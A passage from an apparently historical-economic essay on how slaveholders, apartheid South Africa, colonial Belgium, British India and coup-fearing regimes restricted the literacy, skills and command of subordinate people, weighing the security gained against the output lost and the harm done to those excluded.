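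Only a year before that act, the colony's assembly had bought the freedom of an enslaved healer named Caesar and given him a pension in return for his recipe for a poison remedy. According to the Charleston County Public Library, the remedy was made mainly from two common herbs, plantain and horehound. White colonists wanted an antidote because they feared being poisoned by enslaved people with knowledge like Caesar's.

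In its 1829 session, Georgia's legislature passed another narrow ban, a separate act that barred enslaved and free Black people from setting type in printing offices. Typesetters handled every word before publication and had the means to print their own pamphlets. The ban also protected the literacy ban, since they would have learned to recognise words as they worked.

The federal government restricted who could carry the mail. Enslaved men had carried it in the South for years, and Postmaster General Joseph Habersham defended the practice in April 1801, after a Kentucky contractor drew complaints for employing an enslaved carrier. In a letter quoted in the US Postal Service's history *African-American Postal Workers in the 19th Century*, Habersham replied that slaves were generally "more trustworthy than that class of white men who will perform such services" and that most southern contractors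 used them.

Habersham's successor, Gideon Granger, took the opposite view within a year. In March 1802 he recommended a ban on Black mail carriers to Senator James Jackson of Georgia. *Postal Dreams Deferred* (Whitley, 2024) describes the two explanations he gave. Officially, Granger said robbers would target Black carriers because many states did not let Black people testify against white people. In a private letter he gave another reason, which he called "too delicate to engraft into a report which may become public".

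Granger was thinking of the revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and of conspiracies in Virginia and South Carolina. He wrote that the "most active and intelligent" slaves became post riders. By meeting people every day, they would learn that a man's rights did not depend on his colour, and in time they would teach others. An able rider might also see that he could use the postal network to spread a plan from town to town and coordinate a revolt. The qualities that made a carrier good at the job, such as intelligence and knowledge of the roads, were almost the same as those Granger feared.

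On May 3, 1802, Congress limited mail carrying to "no other than a free white person" from that November, with a $50 fine for each offence, half of which went to whoever brought the case. Since the law excluded free Black people too, Whitley infers that Congress feared them more than it feared slaves. It is unclear why Granger, who came from Connecticut, raised the alarm, since Whitley finds no sign that Jackson had asked him to. Congress removed the colour bar in 1865, and the postal regulations dropped the wording in 1866.

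One case shows how the new rule burdened employers. Thomas Ward and John Simpson, who held the contract between New York and Philadelphia, did not know about the rule and went on using "several confidential black men" as drivers. When they learned of the law, they replaced the drivers with white men and asked President Jefferson for a pardon. Jefferson would not pardon them before a conviction, so Ward arranged a friendly prosecution and received his pardon in July 1806.

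Neither this case nor Habersham's letter measures the lost output. Habersham was comparing enslaved carriers with white men willing to work at the going rate, and a contractor could presumably have found more reliable white carriers by paying more. If so, the ban led to higher wages where contractors paid more and worse service where they did not.

### The exemptions for owners

Virginia's medicine law did not apply when an owner ordered the treatment in his own household. It also allowed treatment in another household if the patient's master or mistress and the healer's owner both agreed. Owners could therefore keep using enslaved healers and share them with neighbours.

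The same Virginia act treated guns similarly. It prohibited enslaved people from carrying weapons, but those on frontier plantations could have guns if the owner applied to a justice of the peace for a licence. Frontier planters wanted armed help against attack, and the legislators accepted some extra danger to let them have it.

These exemptions show that the legislators knew the restrictions would make enslaved people less useful to their owners. The legislators also treated a dangerous ability as acceptable when a white person supervised its use. Supervision was a weak safeguard for medicine. If legislators could not tell a remedy from a poison, most owners probably couldn't either, and an owner's consent mainly showed that he trusted the healer.

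Literacy laws usually gave owners no such exemption. Georgia, North Carolina and South Carolina barred owners from teaching even their own slaves to read. A plausible reason is that reading is much harder to supervise. An owner could take back a gun or be present when a healer gave a dose, but a person who had learned to read could do it anywhere, could teach others, and could not be made to forget. Virginia was more lenient, since its 1831 law punished white people who taught slaves for pay but allowed an owner's family to teach them without pay.

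North Carolina's exemption for figures also served owners because, as Andrews points out, workers who knew arithmetic could keep accounts and help owners manage their money. The exemption was a slightly awkward compromise, since schools of the period taught arithmetic by having pupils write out rules and examples. A worker who knew only figures could count bales and add up weights but would have needed help with a letter or an invoice.

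### What owners gained from skill

Slave prices are the best evidence that skill was valuable to owners. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's *Time on the Cross* (1974) and Laurence Kotlikoff's 1979 study of sales in New Orleans both found that buyers paid a premium for skilled workers such as blacksmiths and carpenters. A buyer who paid more for a blacksmith expected the extra earnings to outweigh any added risk that he would escape. The premium therefore roughly measures what the skill was worth to an owner after allowing for the owner's own risk.

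The premiums for skilled enslaved workers do not measure the cost of the literacy bans. Most of these skills were crafts that owners could legally teach, and a good blacksmith did not have to read. Owners also chose which workers to train, and those workers may already have been more capable, so the premiums may partly reflect ability they had before training.

Owners could profit from a skill without selling the worker. They hired out artisans and kept the wages, or let an artisan find his own jobs in return for a fixed payment. Frederick Douglass, a ship caulker, made the second kind of arrangement with Hugh Auld in 1838 and paid him $3 a week. This gave Auld a steady income with almost no supervision, but it also gave Douglass experience of living independently. Within months, Douglass escaped to the North.

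Some owners also taught or tolerated reading and writing because they found literacy useful for particular jobs. Ortiz (2022), in *To Read or Not to Read*, studied interviews that government writers conducted in the 1930s with people who had been enslaved. One man recalled that his owner taught some slaves to read and write so that they could record cotton in the field. Another said that the owner's family helped his father learn to read, write and calculate as a reward for keeping the peace and obeying. Densu adds that some large plantations trained house servants to help with records.

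Other teachers had no economic motive. A white boy secretly taught his enslaved playmate and slipped him newspapers. One woman began giving lessons without knowing they were illegal, and stopped when her son told her. Her case is slight evidence that the bans changed behaviour, at least among people who had not thought of reading as dangerous.

Ortiz concludes that owners who opposed literacy usually did so for reasons of status. They thought books did not suit a slave, whatever the books contained, and worried that educated workers would be harder to dominate. If Ortiz is right, many owners would have forbidden reading even if it had posed no threat of forgery or revolt. His sources are limited because most former slaves still alive in the 1930s had been children under slavery and would have known more about punishments than about owners' reasons.

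This evidence partly fits Fenoaltea's prediction that owners would restrict workers least in skilled and delicate jobs. Owners did train craftsmen and bookkeepers, but the mail, medicine and printing laws restricted just such jobs. The people who passed those laws would not themselves lose the workers' services.

### Why the law bound every owner

An invented example shows how far an owner's interest could differ from that of the neighbours who shared the risk of revolt. Suppose a county has 500 owners and a revolt would cost each of them 2,000. Teaching one worker to keep accounts earns that worker's owner 100 and raises the chance of a revolt by 0.02 percentage points.

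The extra risk when one owner teaches costs the county's owners 200 in total (0.0002 × 500 × 2,000), but he bears only 0.40 of that and gains 100. If all 500 owners teach, the chance of a revolt rises by 10 percentage points, and each owner loses 200 to gain 100. A ban would leave them all better off, but each owner would still gain by breaking it if the others complied.

A ban is not always in the owners' joint interest. If teaching brought in 300 instead of 100, a ban would leave owners as a group worse off, but a frightened legislature might still impose one. These sums also leave out the harm to the enslaved people who were kept from learning, which no legislature counted.

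South Carolina's legislators understood that an owner's interest could conflict with the public's. Their 1740 act provided for the valuation of many of the slaves whom courts put to death, so that owners "may not be tempted to conceal the crimes of their slaves". Otherwise, an owner who reported a dangerous worker would have lost valuable property for his neighbours' benefit. The act also imposed a fine of £10 a month on anyone who kept slaves on a plantation where no white person lived. An owner saved a salary by not hiring an overseer, but the legislators feared that such places would shelter runaways from other plantations.

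The bans were hard to enforce because lessons took place in private houses, and the owner, who was best placed to notice them, was often the one giving them. Legislators responded by paying informers. South Carolina offered them half the fine in both 1740 and 1834, and the postal law did the same. This was cheap for the state, but it worked only if neighbours were willing to denounce one another. In Savannah, when local custom conflicted with the formal rules on slaves and free Black people, people often followed the custom.

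Some members of the planter class thought the bans had gone too far. Judge O'Neall called for the repeal of the 1834 ban in *The Negro Law of South Carolina*. He had prepared it for the State Agricultural Society, which had asked him to suggest amendments, so he was addressing the men whom the law was supposed to protect. He urged them to be "wise, humane and fearless masters", but the state kept the ban.

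### What the bans cost

No study has isolated how much output owners lost because of the literacy bans. One reason is that enslaved people faced several other obstacles to learning, and many would have remained illiterate without any ban. Stroud observed in 1827, before any of the statewide bans on reading, that a slave who managed to learn must be a "prodigy", since the law guaranteed no free time to study. An enslaved man in Virginia who wrote secretly to the Bishop of London in 1723 needed five weeks to finish the letter, working at night and on Sundays.

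The historian W. E. B. Du Bois thought that about 5% of enslaved people could read by 1860, and some later historians have put the figure nearer 10%. These estimates are rough and likely to miss some people, because those who could read had good reason to hide it. Ortiz also found that most of the people in his interviews had not tried to learn, some because they feared a whipping. Owners caused that fear as much as statutes did, and it existed even in states with no ban.

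Comparing Georgia or South Carolina with Kentucky or Tennessee before and after the bans would not reliably isolate their effect, because these states grew different crops and had different proportions of enslaved people, and the places most afraid of revolt were also the most likely to pass a law. Even with a reliable estimate of the difference in literacy, a researcher would still have to estimate its effect on output. Most enslaved people worked in fields, where reading would have added little to what an owner could sell, so the owners' loss may have been modest and concentrated among those who wanted clerks, printers or skilled managers. This is an inference from the kinds of work people did, as nobody has measured the loss.

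The economists Richard Hornbeck and Trevon Logan calculate in *One Giant Leap* (2023) that emancipation brought gains equivalent to a 4% to 35% rise in the productivity of the whole US economy. Their figure covers the economic cost of slavery as a whole. Owners forced people to work in conditions that no free worker would have accepted for the value of what they produced, and the enslaved bore most of that cost. Hornbeck and Logan did not estimate the economic cost of illiteracy, and their figure does not show what an owner would have gained by teaching a worker to read.

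## Barring subject peoples from skilled work and command in South Africa and the Congo

Literacy bans may have reduced slaveholders' output only slightly, but twentieth-century governments that restricted skills were running mines, railways and factories, where lost output was harder to ignore. White governments in South Africa kept Black workers out of many skilled jobs from 1911 until about 1980. Belgium ruled the Congo from 1908 to 1960 and spread primary schooling widely there, but produced very few Congolese graduates and no Congolese army officers.

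### The colour bar in the mines

South Africa's Mines and Works Act of 1911 set up a board to certify workers for hazardous jobs. Its stated purpose was safety, but the economist Thomas Hazlett, writing for Econlib, explains that it disqualified workers who were not white. The Chamber of Mines, which represented the mine owners, sued, and the courts struck down the act in 1923. Parliament restored the rule in a second act in 1926. Many Black miners could already do the work but could not lawfully hold the job, so this colour bar restricted their positions more than their knowledge.

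According to *Miners' Strike*, the statute protected about 7,000 white jobs, while custom, public opinion and union pressure protected another 14,000. In September 1918 white miners also won a "status quo" agreement that froze the division of semi-skilled jobs between the races.

White miners defended the colour bar mainly to protect their wages. In 1921, according to Mining Weekly's *The lead up to the 1922 Rand Revolt* (2013), the mines paid £10.64 million to 21,500 white employees and £5.96 million to 179,000 Black employees, about £495 each against £33. Some of that gap reflected skill, but any white miner could see that the company would save money by replacing him with a Black miner. The government admitted that it wanted the 1926 act to "counteract the force of economic advantages at present enjoyed by the native". The mine owners' conduct is further evidence that fear of revolt was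 not the main motive. They had much to lose if skilled Black miners turned against them, yet they paid for lawsuits against the bar.

The owners wanted cheap labour at every level of skill, not racial equality, and the colour bar gave them cheap labour only in unskilled jobs. Times Higher Education's *The collapse of a contradiction* describes how the state confined Black landholding to reserves too poor to live on, which forced people to work on white-owned farms and mines.

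In late 1921, with the gold price falling, the Chamber announced that it would dismiss 2,000 white semi-skilled workers and give their jobs to Black workers. At average wages this would have saved about £0.9 million a year, or about 6% of the wage bill, though Black workers in those jobs would presumably have earned more than the average Black worker. White miners went on strike. In February 1922 the owners offered to limit the change to low-grade mines and displace only 1,000 men, but the Federation of Labour refused (Evening Post, *Employers' Offer*, 1922). The strikers seized the mines, the government sent in 7,000 troops with tanks, artillery and aircraft, and about 250 people died.

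Under the 1918 agreement, the mines employed 7.4 Black workers for each white one. After the owners won the strike, they raised the ratio to 11.4. But in the next election, in 1924, white voters brought in a coalition of Afrikaner nationalists and the white labour party, and the ratio fell to 8.8 by 1929 and 6.4 by 1953. The state also took on some of the cost of employing more white workers. Between 1924 and 1933 the railways increased their white staff from 4,760 to 17,783 and cut their Black staff from 37,564 to 22,008, although white workers cost more.

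### Bantu Education and job reservation

The National Party won power in 1948 and extended the restrictions from jobs to schooling. The Bantu Education Act of 1953 put Black schools, many of them run by missions, under central government control. Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister responsible, told the Senate in June 1954 that Black people had no place in the white community above the level of certain forms of labour. Even before the Act, in 1952, the state spent about 5% as much on each Black child's schooling as on each white child's.

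Bantu Education was a general restriction because it worsened the schooling that every skilled job depends on. The more specific Industrial Conciliation Act of 1956 let the labour minister reserve named jobs for white workers in named industries and districts. White unions could also bargain for minimum wages high enough to price Black workers out. A 1951 law allowed Black builders to train in skilled trades but limited where they could practise them, and made it an offence for them to do skilled work in white homes.

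Enforcement was expensive. Black workers needed official approval to change employers or move to a city, and by 1967 the state was prosecuting nearly 700,000 people a year for breaking these rules, according to Econ3x3's *Decades on, the labour distortions of apartheid persist* (2026).

Fear played a larger part in this period than in the mines of the 1920s. In 1970 the labour minister told Parliament that the survival of the whites was worth more than any temporary economic benefit, and accused the opposition, which wanted to train more Black workers, of trying to destroy the country's political order. Until 1975 no Black soldier could give orders to a white one. But poorer whites, who had the most to lose from competition, remained apartheid's strongest supporters, and white farmers backed limits on industrial jobs for Black workers because they wanted a large supply of cheap labour. It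 is hard to say whether the talk of survival was more about revolt or wages.

### Skilled work under other titles

By the late 1960s employers could not find enough white artisans (workers qualified in a trade). In 1969 the building industry asked permission to use Black bricklayers and plasterers. The government refused and told the industry to attract more white workers first. The colour bar later led the government to lower the standard of training for white artisans by opening a centre where young white men took a 15-week course, spent a year and a half with an employer, and then received an artisan's full status and pay.

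Many employers broke the rules. In 1971 a builders' association in Durban reported that about a third of the workers doing jobs reserved for whites were Black. Other employers applied for exemptions, and the government let 4,686 Black workers into reserved jobs in 1972, about 2,000 more than the year before.

The most common solution was to split the artisan's job. Employers and white unions agreed to keep the title and the most skilled parts for white workers and give the rest to Black "operatives" at lower pay. From 1972, a railway artisan could supervise up to four assistants, who learned the trade on the job and could take the trade test after about five years. The labour minister told Parliament in 1973 that Black workers were lawfully doing a large part of what had been artisans' work. Government surveys of the metal industry show this pattern.

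| Metal industry | 1969 | 1977 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black semi-skilled workers | 29,132 | 101,660 | 188,514 |
| Black artisans | 0 | 360 | 2,731 |
| White artisans | 64,831 | 72,428 | 70,746 |

The industry was also mechanising, so not all of the new semi-skilled workers were doing artisans' work under another name. Splitting jobs still recovered much of the lost output. White artisans kept their rank and often became supervisors. Employers got cheaper labour, and Black workers did skilled tasks without the pay or the qualification.

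### The retreat

In 1973 the South African government announced that Black workers could do skilled work in white areas. Four years later it appointed the Wiehahn Commission to review labour law, and in May 1979 the commission recommended legal recognition for Black unions and an end to statutory job reservation, as South African History Online's *1 May 1979* records. But according to a United Nations document, five job reservations were still in force and Parliament had not repealed the law behind them.

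Economic historians disagree about what drove the retreat. Mariotti (2009), in *Labor Markets in South Africa During Apartheid*, attributes it to white voters' interests. As more whites stayed longer at school, fewer wanted semi-skilled jobs, so they stopped resisting when employers gave those jobs to Black workers, and they gained from the change. *The Aim and Legacy of the Commission of Inquiry into Labour Legislation* instead presents the Wiehahn Commission as a response to Black militancy, above all the Durban strikes of 1973 and the uprising of 1976.

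The two accounts mostly explain different events. Employers were already splitting jobs and winning exemptions before 1973, which supports Mariotti on semi-skilled work, but the strikes explain the recognition of Black unions much better. Van Zyl-Hermann (2021) finds that the reforms were against the interests of less skilled white workers. The bar lasted longer where white unions were strong. *Changes in the racial division of labour during the apartheid era* reports that Black workers advanced much further in clerical and sales jobs than in the skilled trades.

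### Estimates of the cost

One way to estimate the economic cost is to compare South Africa's growth with that of similar countries, as Moll does in *South Africa after apartheid* using nineteen other middle-income developing countries. From 1950 to 1988 South Africa's economy grew by 4.1% a year, compared with 4.5% for the whole group, which put it eleventh of twenty. Over 38 years, that difference would leave an economy about 14% smaller. Moll thinks the true shortfall was larger, because South Africa's minerals, stable government and existing industry should have put it near the top. He suggests that apartheid may have held the economy back most by slowing the growth of Black workers' skills.

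The comparison can't isolate the effect of restricting skilled work, and Moll lists other causes, such as tariffs that discouraged exports and costly projects for national self-sufficiency. The timing also fits poorly with skill shortages as the cause. South Africa ranked fifteenth in the 1950s, before the worst shortages, and sixth in the 1980s, after them. The later ranking was higher partly because a debt crisis hit many of the other countries that decade.

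Some evidence suggests that the cost to white South Africans as a group was small for a long time. Moll's *Mishap or crisis*, written while apartheid was still in force, argued that the system may have helped growth in the early post-war years because it was cheap to run and supplied white firms with low-paid unskilled labour. Moll thought the balance shifted from the late 1960s, as industry came to need skilled workers and the government spent more on defence and on separate administrations for Black areas. If that is right, the laws that deprived employers of skilled workers also supplied them with low-paid ones, and for two decades the gain may have covered the loss. That gain came out of the wages of Black workers, so it does not measure what apartheid cost the country's people.

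*Legacy of apartheid* (Nesongano, Newman and colleagues, 2026) compares industries and districts within South Africa to examine whether apartheid's labour rules still affect firms. According to Nesongano's summary for Econ3x3, the study matched the official decrees on jobs and wages with tax and payroll records from 2012 to 2018. Labour misallocation, in which workers are stuck in less productive firms while more productive ones struggle to hire, was 4% to 14% higher in the industries and districts where the state had enforced the rules most. It was 8% higher where ministers had reserved jobs by decree. Yet firms in those places were not less productive on average.

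These percentages measure how badly workers are distributed among firms, so they do not translate directly into lost national income. A comparison between districts also misses any harm that affected all of them. Bantu Education applied throughout the country, so its effects would hardly show up in such a study.

### Schools without graduates in the Belgian Congo

Belgium left most Congolese schooling to Catholic missions, which were cheap because priests and nuns drew no salaries. The number of pupils rose from about 46,000 in 1908 to 1.7 million in 1957. *Colonial education and post-colonial governance in the Congo and Indonesia* (Frankema, 2016) describes the system the government planned in 1925, in which children could attend for two years and then, in towns, for three more. A few boys went on to vocational courses for tradesmen, clerks or teachers. Employers wanted such workers, and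 *Mining, Paternalism and the Spread of Education in the Congo since 1920* (2019) finds that demand from the mining industry did much to spread schooling.

Officials stopped there partly because they feared that educated Congolese would read communist and Pan-African writing. They also had little use for Congolese graduates, because Belgians filled the senior posts. In the late 1930s the colony had 728 European administrators, compared with an average of 94 in a sample of 33 African colonies. As long as Belgium could fill these posts with its own people, it lost little by not training Congolese for them.

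The Belgian Congo's first university, Lovanium, opened in 1954 with 33 students, 11 of them Congolese. By 1960 only 0.1% of Congolese pupils were in higher education, compared with 0.4% in the rest of Africa, according to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history. *Belgian Colonial Education Policy* reports that at independence the Congo had 16 Congolese university graduates in a population of more than thirteen million, and no Congolese engineers or physicians.

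The army, the Force Publique, had about 23,500 men under white officers. Congolese soldiers could rise no higher than sergeant until shortly before independence, when a handful became adjutants, the highest rank below officer. On 5 July 1960, five days after independence, the garrisons at Léopoldville and Thysville mutinied against their officers. The revolt spread, Belgium sent troops to protect its citizens, and the country fell into five years of secession and civil conflict known as the Congo Crisis.

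### Whether the restriction caused the collapse

The exclusion of Congolese from command is strongly linked to the mutiny. The soldiers wanted the European officers replaced, above all their commander, Émile Janssens, who had insisted that independence would change nothing in the army. The exclusion gave the soldiers their grievance and left the new government with no trained Congolese officers to put in charge. The government promoted men very quickly. Justin Kokolo, an adjutant before independence, was a colonel when he died that November.

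Janssens's conduct also mattered, and a more tactful commander who promised promotions might have gained some time. But the policy had already failed to keep the army obedient under Belgian rule. In 1944, Black non-commissioned officers led about a hundred soldiers in a mutiny at Luluabourg. The mutineers' immediate complaint was a vaccination plan, but they also resented how white officers treated them. Sergeants evidently had enough skill and authority to lead a revolt, so closing the higher ranks removed less danger than the Belgians may have thought.

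The link to the country's longer decline is weaker. Frankema tests it by comparing the Congo with Indonesia. For most of the years from 1920 to 1950, the Dutch enrolled a smaller share of children in primary school than the Belgians did in the Congo, but they let a few Indonesians continue to university. Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, was an engineer, and his deputy Mohammed Hatta had studied economics in Rotterdam. The Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba had taken a one-year course for postal clerks, and Joseph Mobutu, who ruled from 1965 to 1997, had studied accounting and secretarial work in the army.

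Indonesia and the Congo both came under long, corrupt dictatorships. Suharto called on university-trained economists and presided over rapid growth in Indonesia, while Mobutu let the Congo's economy and schools collapse. But Sukarno's education did not prevent hyperinflation, and the Congo expanded secondary schooling quickly after independence, with enrollment rising from about 1% of the age group in 1960 to 20% in 1980. Schooling collapsed later, under Mobutu, who distrusted intellectuals and had Western support. Regional rivalries and quarrels among party leaders had also become severe before independence. Frankema concludes that wider access to higher education would have made the Congo's collapse less likely, but that it is difficult to know whether it would have prevented it. A comparison of only two countries cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

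### A cost that arrives late

Restricting training lowers the controller's risk immediately, but decades later it may leave the controller without the trained people it needs. The Congo became independent in 1960, 25 years earlier than the architects of Belgian policy had expected at the end of the Second World War. It got its first university in 1954, which would have been early enough for independence in 1985.

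An invented example shows how the decision to delay training depends on the date of the handover. Suppose it takes 15 years to train a class of officers and officials, and having them around adds 5 a year to the controller's expected losses from revolt. A handover will come in either 15 or 30 years, and will cause a loss of 200 if nobody is ready. Waiting 15 years to start training avoids 75 in expected losses from revolt, so it is better for the controller unless the chance of an early handover is above 37.5%. If the controller will bear only a quarter of the 200, waiting is always better for it, even when an early handover is certain.

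South Africa's government stayed in power long enough to face some of the consequences of its own restrictions. Children who entered school under the 1953 act were reaching working age as the shortages of skilled workers became acute, and lifting the bar on skilled jobs did not end those shortages. The metal industry opened its artisan jobs to Black workers in 1978, but seven years later it had 2,571 Black apprentices and 17,429 white ones.

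The restrictions continued to do harm after apartheid ended, mostly to the people whom the state had refused to teach. Fourie, in *The economics of apartheid*, explains that the shortage of semi-skilled workers had pushed manufacturers to invest too heavily in machinery, so industry created few jobs for unskilled people, the level for which Bantu Education had prepared its pupils. South Africa lost more than 890,000 jobs between 1989 and 1999 while the number of skilled workers grew. *Coordination Failure and Employment in South Africa* attributes this to a trap in which firms use technology that suits skilled staff because too few Black workers have been trained for any other kind, and no firm can switch alone.

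Belgium may even have gained from the Congo's lack of trained negotiators. At talks in Brussels in 1960, the Congolese delegates, mostly clerks, teachers, journalists and tradesmen, faced professional politicians. The Congolese agreed to dissolve a colonial body, the Comité Spécial du Katanga, which left the new state with only a minority share in Union Minière, the country's largest mining company. Frankema blames this outcome on the delegates' inexperience.

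## Soldiers and palace servants kept weak or made able

A mine can run for years with too few skilled workers if its owners pay enough for substitutes, but soldiers who can't fight and secretaries who can't read are hardly worth keeping. The abilities that make them useful therefore overlap heavily with those that make them dangerous. Soldiers who can defend a palace can also storm it, and a secretary who can sort the ruler's letters can also withhold them.

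Some rulers kept their soldiers and palace servants weak and accepted poorer service. Others trained them as well as they could and relied on circumstances such as foreign birth or the lack of a family to keep them loyal. The second approach was no kinder to them. The Ming emperors staffed their palace with castrated men, and the sultans of Egypt bought their best soldiers as boys.

### The Indian Army after 1857

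In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the East India Company's Bengal Army mutinied at Meerut, and the revolt spread across northern India. At the time, the Company had about 45,000 European soldiers and more than 200,000 Indian soldiers in India. After suppressing the revolt, the British government took over the Company's territories and armies. A royal commission under Jonathan Peel, the secretary of state for war, recommended at least one European soldier for every two Indians in Bengal, and one for every three in Madras and Bombay.

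The British also limited the weapons of their Indian soldiers. They reserved nearly all the artillery for Europeans and left Indian gunners little more than some light mountain batteries. Indian infantry generally carried an older rifle than British infantry. In the Afghan war of 1878 to 1880, most Indian regiments had the Snider, while British regiments had the faster-firing Martini-Henry.

The British also tried to keep Indian soldiers from uniting against them. Charles Wood, the secretary of state for India, wanted each regiment to have a neighbour "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it". Some regiments had separate companies of Sikhs, Muslims and Hindus. Others came from a single community and served beside regiments from a different one. This made a conspiracy harder to organise without reducing the soldiers' skill.

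The most regular cost was money, since a British soldier cost several times as much as an Indian one and Indian taxpayers paid for both. The effect in battle is harder to isolate. At Maiwand in July 1880, an Afghan army killed nearly 1,000 men of a British and Indian brigade of about 2,500. Two of the brigade's three infantry battalions were Indian and carried Snider rifles, and hastily trained British infantrymen crewed half of its twelve guns. With more Indian gunners, the brigade might have had properly trained crews. But the Afghans had far more men and more than twice as many guns, so better rifles would probably not have saved the brigade.

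In the autumn of 1914, two Indian infantry divisions landed at Marseille to fight the Germans. They had to exchange their rifles for the current model and depended on British gunners for field artillery. An older restriction, which ranked Indian officers below the most junior British officer, may have hurt them more. Because of it, a battalion relied on about a dozen British officers who spoke its soldiers' languages, and the army struggled to replace those officers when they died.

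The British relaxed these rules slowly. They opened full commissions to Indians near the end of the First World War and raised the first Indian field artillery regiment in 1935. By 1945 the army had more than two million men and over 8,000 Indian officers. The old limits on command would have made this expansion very difficult.

The army never had another revolt on the scale of 1857, although a regiment mutinied at Singapore in 1915 and tens of thousands of Indian prisoners joined a force allied with Japan in the Second World War. The restrictions don't fully explain the absence of another large revolt, because the British also recruited less from the regions that had rebelled and took more care not to offend soldiers' religions.

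### Guarding against coups

Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for the steps a ruler takes to stop the army from seizing power. Quinlivan (1999) examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria in *Coup-Proofing*, and points out that the methods repeat principles colonial powers had long used when recruiting soldiers. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in the last of them, was still president 29 years later.

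All three governments gave the posts that would matter most in a coup to relatives or to members of a trusted tribe or sect. Each also built a second army, which answered to the ruler through separate commanders. This army only had to be strong enough to fight off disloyal units that got near the centre of government, not to win a civil war. Several security agencies watched the soldiers and one another.

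A ruler who needs a large army has to arm people he trusts less, because there are too few people he trusts fully. Men aged 20 to 39 made up about 14% of Iraq's population, so Quinlivan calculates that a community would need more than 70,000 people to supply the 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers of one division, even if every man of that age served. Saddam Hussein's tribe had some 20,000 people, about 0.1% of the population, and could have supplied only about 3,000 soldiers.

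The second army can be a danger too. In 1984, when Asad was recovering from a serious illness, his brother Rifaat moved four brigades of one such force into Damascus. Other special units blocked him until he backed down.

Quinlivan's best evidence of the harm to military performance comes from the 1973 war against Israel. Egypt and Syria had each just received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave its tanks to units it trusted to protect the government, and launched its surprise first assault without them. Syria's T-62s fought only in desperate later attacks. The comparison is slightly unfair to Syria, because its commanders also wanted a strong reserve to exploit a breakthrough.

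Poor coordination is another drawback. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard, the country's second army, had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

### Do rulers want ignorant officers?

Quinlivan argues that coup-fearing rulers encourage technical skill in the regular army. A trained officer who plans a coup will conclude that he needs several times the strength of the forces guarding the capital, while an amateur might attempt one with less. The trained officer must recruit more units and exchange more messages, so the security agencies are more likely to find out.

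Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that an officer who can win battles can also run a conspiracy, and that other soldiers are likely to follow him. Exercises with live ammunition give him practice and an excuse to move troops towards the capital. She expects rulers who fear a coup to pass over able officers, restrict training, give orders directly from the palace and discourage officers from talking to one another. Each measure also makes the army worse at fighting a foreign enemy.

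Quinlivan and Talmadge differ on how much of what makes an army useful also makes it dangerous. Quinlivan's view would mean that a ruler can allow a good deal of skill and still be fairly safe, provided that the second army is strong. Nearly everything useful would be dangerous if Talmadge is right, and South Vietnam, which she studied in detail, supports her. In 1957 the head of the American advisory group there reported that officers who did their jobs efficiently were being transferred to other duties. A South Vietnamese general later said that President Nguyen Van Thieu did not want good men in leading military positions because he feared a coup. Under the guardianship model, this is a worse policy than keeping the able general and giving him fewer troops.

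### Statistical studies of war

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, compared the two sides in battles between states. They measured performance by the number of attackers killed for each defender killed, according to Sudduth (2016) in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*. The more the attacker had coup-proofed its army compared with the defender, the more men it lost for each defender killed. Pilster and Böhmelt attribute this to weaker leadership, less initiative and poor coordination between units.

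Deaths are an imperfect measure, however. In *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), Talmadge points out that an army may lose few men because it is skilled or because it surrenders at once. High losses may come from bad generals or from soldiers who refuse to give up.

In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge (2018) studied which countries won their wars. Many earlier researchers had judged relations between governments and armies by whether a country had recently had a coup. By that measure, the United States and Iraq looked the same in 1991, although the United States had no coups because its officers accepted civilian rule, and Iraq had none because Saddam had purged anyone capable of removing him. Narang and Talmadge instead answered thirteen questions about each country at war over roughly the last century, such as whether an intelligence agency watched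 the army.

Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose. Armies with a large role in running the country lost at nearly three times the rate of others. Paramilitary forces and political indoctrination made no significant difference.

These results suggest that choosing bad officers harms a ruler much more than keeping a second force. But the threefold figure is probably imprecise, because probably only a few armies excluded officers on grounds such as ethnicity or ideology. Chicago Policy Review reports that all of these armies lost in under six months, which would be surprising in a large group. The sample also contains only countries that went to war, so it may miss rulers who avoided fighting because they knew their armies were weak.

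Poverty may also explain part of the relationship, since poor countries have more coups and tend to fight badly for other reasons, such as a lack of education and equipment. Narang and Talmadge still found the relationship after controlling for material strength and type of government. Comparing units within one army deals with the problem more directly, since they all belong to the same country.

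### The Vietnamese and Iraqi armies

North and South Vietnam were both former French colonies with authoritarian governments and similar economies, but their armies were very different. The Communist Party in the North had no history of coups, and many of its leaders were also senior officers, so it could let commanders make decisions in battle and encourage soldiers to discuss their mistakes.

In South Vietnam, officers attempted a coup in 1960 and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in another in 1963. Diem and later Thieu kept separate chains of command for the airborne troops, marines and rangers, so that they could use one against another. The government also discouraged training. During the first half of 1969, 66% of the army's manoeuvre battalions did no training, and only 4% did a month or more. The country had the facilities, and its American advisers were pressing it to use them.

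The exception was the 1st Division, stationed near the border with the North. It was too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup, and it faced some of the heaviest fighting in the country. Thieu gave it a capable commander, Ngo Quang Truong, who chose his battalion commanders for their records and held regular, realistic exercises. Talmadge found that the division fought about as well as North Vietnamese units.

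The 1st Division is good evidence that South Vietnamese soldiers could fight well despite weak nationalism or a colonial past. It is weaker evidence about how much each restriction reduced the army's effectiveness, because the division had an unusually good general and frequent combat would have taught its soldiers a lot even without exercises. The division's record also doesn't show that Thieu was wrong to restrict the others, because well-trained troops near Saigon might have overthrown him. The United States also bore part of the burden of the restrictions, since it sent more help when the South Vietnamese army did badly.

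Talmadge's other pair is Iraq and Iran, which fought from 1980 to 1988. Iraq invaded with an army that Saddam had weakened in most of the ways she describes. *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* (Bharadvaj and Woods, 2022) quotes an Iraqi general who recalled that nine divisions advanced along nine roads with no main line of attack. Parts of the air force had loaded unsuitable bombs and the wrong amounts of fuel because they learned only hours beforehand that the operation was not an exercise.

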